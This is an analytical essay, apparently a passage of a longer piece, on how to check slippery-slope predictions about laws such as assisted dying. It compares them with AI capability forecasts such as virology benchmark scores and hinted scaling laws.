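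A collection like this can show that slippery slopes sometimes happen, but not how often warnings about them come true, because readers had no reason to send in warnings that failed. Fifty good cases would mean a success rate of 50% if opponents had made 100 such warnings, but 1% if they had made 5,000. Failed warnings are also easy to forget. *Slippery Slope Arguments* mentions campaigners who predicted that same-sex marriage would lead to marriage between people and animals, which hasn't happened anywhere.

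One of Volokh's examples has unusually good evidence that the first step helped cause the second. In the 1980s and 1990s, newspapers and officials dismissed the idea that laws against discrimination or hate crimes would lead to gay marriage, and one called it "arrant nonsense". When the highest courts of Vermont and Massachusetts ruled for same-sex couples in 1999 and 2003, both cited their legislature's earlier gay-rights laws in their reasoning, so those laws helped, at least in these two states. But in 2015 the US Supreme Court extended same-sex marriage to the whole country, including states that had never passed such laws.

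The same example shows why a count would need to record separately whether B happened and whether it was bad, since people who favour same-sex marriage regard the outcome as a reform. *Slippery Slope Arguments* describes a further argument by the philosopher Thomas Douglas, that if later generations will accept B, this is some evidence that B is acceptable. That may apply when a whole society changes its mind after reflection, but it is much less convincing when B is brought about by people who already wanted it, such as longstanding opponents of abortion who pass a ban.

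The politics of the graders could also affect a count. In *And the Next Thing You Know…*, Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch report 15 studies, with samples from the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and Chile. Conservatives consistently found slippery-slope arguments more convincing than liberals did, even when the arguments were about things like breaking a diet. In the first study, a person one standard deviation more conservative rated the arguments 0.31 standard deviations more logical. In a later study, where participants rated how likely the chain of events was, the difference was 0.16. These differences are modest and don't show which side judges better, but a panel of graders should include both.

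Volokh suggests research that would address some of these problems. He proposes statistical models to estimate how often slippage happens, with a separate design for each mechanism. He also wants detailed histories of areas such as police surveillance, income tax and smoking bans, to find out which changes came from a slippery slope, and case studies of plausible slopes where no slippage occurred. He warns that all of this is hard to do.

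None of the studies described here starts from a complete list of warnings. Joyce, who wants people to take slippery-slope arguments more seriously, admits that she doesn't know how often they fail and isn't sure how anyone could find out. A researcher could go through the record of every debate on one kind of law, write down each warning, and fix the meaning of B and a deadline before looking at what happened. The researcher would also have to check places that rejected the law. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%, as in the example of the 40 states, the researcher would need about 290 places that adopted A and 290 that didn't. There aren't that many countries, so the researcher would have to combine warnings about many different laws.

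## What can checks of slippery-slope predictions teach about AI predictions?

The table compares slippery-slope predictions with predictions about AI capabilities, using assisted dying as the main policy example.

| | AI capability prediction | Slippery-slope prediction |
|---|---|---|
| What links cause to outcome | Training, tools and elicitation, then what people do with the model | Decisions by voters, legislators, judges and campaigners |
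| How people measure the outcome | Test scores and laboratory trials | The text of laws, official counts and surveys |
| How long it takes | Weeks to a few years | Years to decades |
| Comparable cases | Dozens of models from about nine companies | About 20 places with assisted-dying laws |
| Comparison group | Smaller models, or people working without AI | Places without the first law, which differ in other ways |
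| Who judges | Usually the developer, sometimes outside testers | Researchers and campaigners, with no agreed referee |
| Agreement that the outcome is bad | Wide for weapons, less for automated research | Often none |

A model trained with more compute usually does better on tests whether or not anyone wants it to, but a law changes only when enough people decide to change it. Policy predictions can be measured more directly, because the predicted outcome is often the text of a law, while a test score only stands in for the harm people fear. But AI predictions can be checked much sooner. OpenAI announced its verdicts within two months of its warnings, whereas Britain banned handguns 94 years after the Pistols Act.

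Slippery-slope predictions and AI predictions can both be checked against fewer independent cases than it seems. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models on eight benchmarks, ten times each, and SecureBio publishes a dashboard that scores models from nine companies under identical settings. But successive models from one company share data and methods. Assisted-dying laws are not all independent either. Close and Downar compared data from 20 jurisdictions, some of which borrowed from others' laws. New York recently became the 14th US jurisdiction with such a law, and the Petrie-Flom Center's *New York Enacts Medical Aid in Dying* describes the law as following the standard Oregon model.

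Comparison groups are much easier to arrange for AI predictions than for slippery-slope predictions. Hong and colleagues could randomly assign novices to work with or without AI, but nobody can randomly assign countries to legalise assisted dying. AI developers usually judge their own predictions, while in policy debates each side tends to announce its own verdict. Nearly everyone thinks it would be bad if novices could make pathogens, but many people campaign for the wider access to assisted dying that others warn about.

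### A virology test and an Australian law

Suppose a developer predicts that its next model, trained with ten times the compute of its current one, will score at least 70% on the full Virology Capabilities Test. Suppose also that an opponent of the Australian Capital Territory's assisted-dying law predicts that the legislature will widen the law within two years of an official review. *Barriers and Safeguards* (2026), an appendix to a *Harvard Law Review* note, reports that three years after the law took effect, officials will reconsider its minimum age, its residency requirement and its ban on requests in advance directives, documents in which people state their wishes in case they later can't decide. An assessor can apply the same five early checks to both predictions, starting with the resolution criteria.

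A score on the virology test means little unless the prediction specifies which version of the test it refers to. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the full set of 322 questions, including those with images. That was better than every human expert who had taken the test, though experts often answered only some of the questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also reports 52% for its model, but on the text-only questions, and cautions against treating this as a score on the full test. The prediction also has to specify whether a refusal counts as a wrong answer. On SecureBio's test about human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions but beat GPT-5.5 on the ones it answered, so its rank depends on how refusals are scored.

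The word "widen" is unclear in the Australian prediction. In 2025 Maine cut its 15-day waiting period to seven days in some cases, according to Catholic News Agency (2025). That made the procedure quicker without making anyone newly eligible.

A dispute in Britain shows how much the definitions matter. In *Assisted Dying/Assisted Suicide* (2024), the House of Commons Health and Social Care Committee concluded that places which had legalised assisted dying for the terminally ill had not later extended it to "unbearable suffering". Jones, in *Report from UK parliament refuses to take sides on 'assisted dying'*, calls this inaccurate, because Canada's 2016 law covered only people whose death was reasonably foreseeable and Parliament widened it in 2021. But the committee's report groups Canada with the Netherlands and Belgium as countries whose laws are based on intolerable suffering. If the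 committee sorted countries by their present laws, any country that widened its law would leave the terminal-illness group, so the remaining countries would show no widening however often it had happened. The Australian opponent can avoid this problem by naming the one law and its three limits, and by saying that removing any of them counts as widening.

The developer can also test its prediction by experiment. It can train a series of small models and extrapolate their scores, but small models often score near zero on hard tests, which leaves no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, got round this by giving the models help. In one version they put the first part of a worked solution in the prompt, and in another they blended the model's choice of each next token with that of a stronger model that had seen the solution. Even small models then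 scored above zero, and scores rose smoothly with both help and compute. Slightly simplified, the researchers fitted one curve to all the results:

score = low + (high − low) × σ(b1·C + b2·H + b3)

C is the logarithm of training compute and H is the amount of help. σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, "low" and "high" are the limits of the score, and b1, b2 and b3 are constants. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a model without help.

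Van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained on at most 10^20 FLOP to forecast a 10^23 FLOP model's score on school mathematics. The true score was 25.9%. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of it, while an ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Their forecast covered at least a thousandfold increase in compute, whereas *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary forecasts were useful only if the smaller runs used at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. Both results are backtests, since the larger models already existed, and neither involved biology. To use hints on the virology test, the developer would need a reliable worked solution to each question and small models that can read images.

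The opponent of the Australian law has no such experiment. A poll asking residents whether they would accept each change would test part of the mechanism, but the prediction is about a vote in the legislature. The main evidence has to come from other places, and the answer depends on which of them the territory resembles. Cardus' *An International Comparison of Assisted Dying Regimes* (2026) finds Canada's rules close to those of Spain and the Benelux countries, and much more permissive than those of Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Someone who thinks the territory resembles Canada would expect the law to widen, while someone who thinks it resembles Oregon would expect less change. The Nuffield Trust's *Diverging paths*, a review of nine countries, describes how the older laws have changed, which helps with the comparison but doesn't show which country the territory will follow.

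The sample is also small. If each of the 14 US jurisdictions had a 19% chance of ever widening eligibility and they decided independently, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of them would. And as *Slippery Slope Arguments* points out, a prediction about one society can still be right even if the predicted change hasn't happened in others that differ in relevant ways.

Forecasters as a group have underestimated how fast test scores would rise, so the developer's critics can also correct for that error. Nobody seems to have kept a similar record for people who warn about assisted-dying laws. Both predictions imply earlier events that an assessor can watch for. The developer can test saved versions of its model during training, and the opponent should expect the review to recommend removing at least one of the three limits. If officials recommend keeping all three, the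 opponent's prediction will look much weaker well before its deadline.

The mechanism check gives a less obvious result. The scheduled review makes it easy to foresee a decision about widening the law's limits, but widening them then would be weak evidence of a slippery slope, because the legislature arranged the review when it passed the law. For the model, it is still uncertain whether a good score means it can give a novice useful help.

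### The argument from past alarms

Some people argue that past alarms about new technology were wrong, so alarms about AI probably are too. For example, they point out that rulers once feared coffee houses would breed revolution. Scott Alexander replies on Astral Codex Ten that people also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. To use the pattern as evidence, someone would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers. Alexander suspects that nobody has done this and that it may be impossible. A single false alarm is almost no evidence, especially if someone went looking for it, because everybody already knew that at least one alarm had been false.

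Alexander finds the same flaw in an argument made by people worried about AI. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. This example refutes anyone who is completely certain that superhuman AI is impossible, but few people are. Experts have also been right to call some things impossible, such as perpetual motion.

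In *The doomers were right* (2025), the blogger algon33 reviewed a list of old warnings and argued that many had come true. Machines put textile workers out of work, books weakened the habit of memorising long poems, and coffee houses helped revolutionaries. These examples are good evidence against the view that the old warnings were silly. But most of the warnings were right only about the effect, and whether it was harmful is open to dispute, since few people would give up books to get the memorising back.

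Algon chose these examples too. titotal, whose *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* criticizes a well-known AI forecast, responded by listing failed warnings, including predictions of the Rapture and of mass death from the Y2K bug. titotal mainly argued that a hand-picked list of failures or successes is a very poor way to judge any particular warning, and that someone would have to collect unbiased data.

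Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, and found 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the warning and later evidence gave high confidence that the suspected risk wasn't there. Four cases qualified: a 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of corn. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and for about another third the evidence was still unsettled.

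The strict definition accounts for some of this. It leaves out alarms that never led to regulation, such as the supposed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism, which most people would call a false alarm. But even if all the remaining cases, roughly 26, counted as false alarms, only about a third of the critics' examples would hold up. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored dangers. Their count is good evidence about the quality of the critics' examples, but it can't support this broader conclusion, because it started from alleged false alarms and so missed both the warnings that everyone accepts and the false ones that everyone has forgotten.

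Coffee is also on this list, for a claimed link with pancreatic cancer. One warning about coffee partly came true, and regulators never acted on another, so anyone who counts "the coffee scare" has to say which warning they mean.

Even a sound base rate wouldn't justify ignoring AI warnings. If nine alarms in ten were false, a new one would still have a 10% chance of being right in the absence of other evidence, which can be enough to justify safeguards. For AI, people usually have other evidence, because they can test current models.

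### Practices worth copying

Policy researchers learned to seek exact quotations, because people remember old warnings in ways that fit what happened later. AI forecasters should likewise record their predictions before the outcome is known, as Parry and colleagues did for the laboratory trial.

A fair record of OpenAI's December 2025 cybersecurity warning would count failures as well as successes. It would include both GPT-5.2-Codex, which fell below the High threshold, and the later model that OpenAI treated as High.

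Researchers also need to decide in advance how they will classify outcomes. Hansen and Tickner had an explicit definition of a false alarm, but they devised their other categories after studying the cases, so a sceptic can suspect that they chose categories to suit their conclusion. Someone who keeps a register of AI predictions could avoid this suspicion by writing down the test version, how refusals will be treated and the deadline before any model takes the test.

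Reactions to the British committee's report show why the judges should be independent. On the day the report came out, Dignity in Dying, which campaigns for legalisation, announced in *Assisted dying law for UK now matter of 'when' not 'if'* (2024) that it showed no slippery slope. A day later Jones, who opposes legalisation, cited Canada as evidence that the MPs were wrong. SecureBio is closer to a neutral judge for AI, but it had only eight days with GPT-5.5 and needed OpenAI's cooperation to test it before release. A panel that included both worried and sceptical specialists would be harder to dismiss.

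### Where the comparison breaks down

Slippery-slope predictions often fail because people decide not to take the next step. Governments could have extended plain packaging from tobacco to beer, but none has. Once a model has been trained, what it knows no longer depends on such a decision. If it has learned virology, the developer can restrict who uses it or train it to refuse requests, but the knowledge is still there for anyone who gets round those measures. A long record of failed policy warnings is therefore weak evidence about whether larger models will gain dangerous skills.

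The risk can also rise steadily for AI, like the drug doses in Alexander's example on Astral Codex Ten, but it doesn't have to for policy.

Companies decide whether to train a larger model, and criminals decide whether to use it, partly in response to warnings about AI. Compared with a forecast of a test score, a prediction that AI will contribute to an epidemic by 2030 is therefore more like a policy prediction.

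Some predictions about AI are slippery-slope predictions in the full sense. Suppose someone had warned in 2023 that Anthropic would loosen its safety rules when they became hard to follow. The company dropped its sixfold buffer in 2024, and the reasons it gave may well have been good. No training run could have tested the warning. The best evidence at the time would have been how other companies had treated their voluntary commitments.
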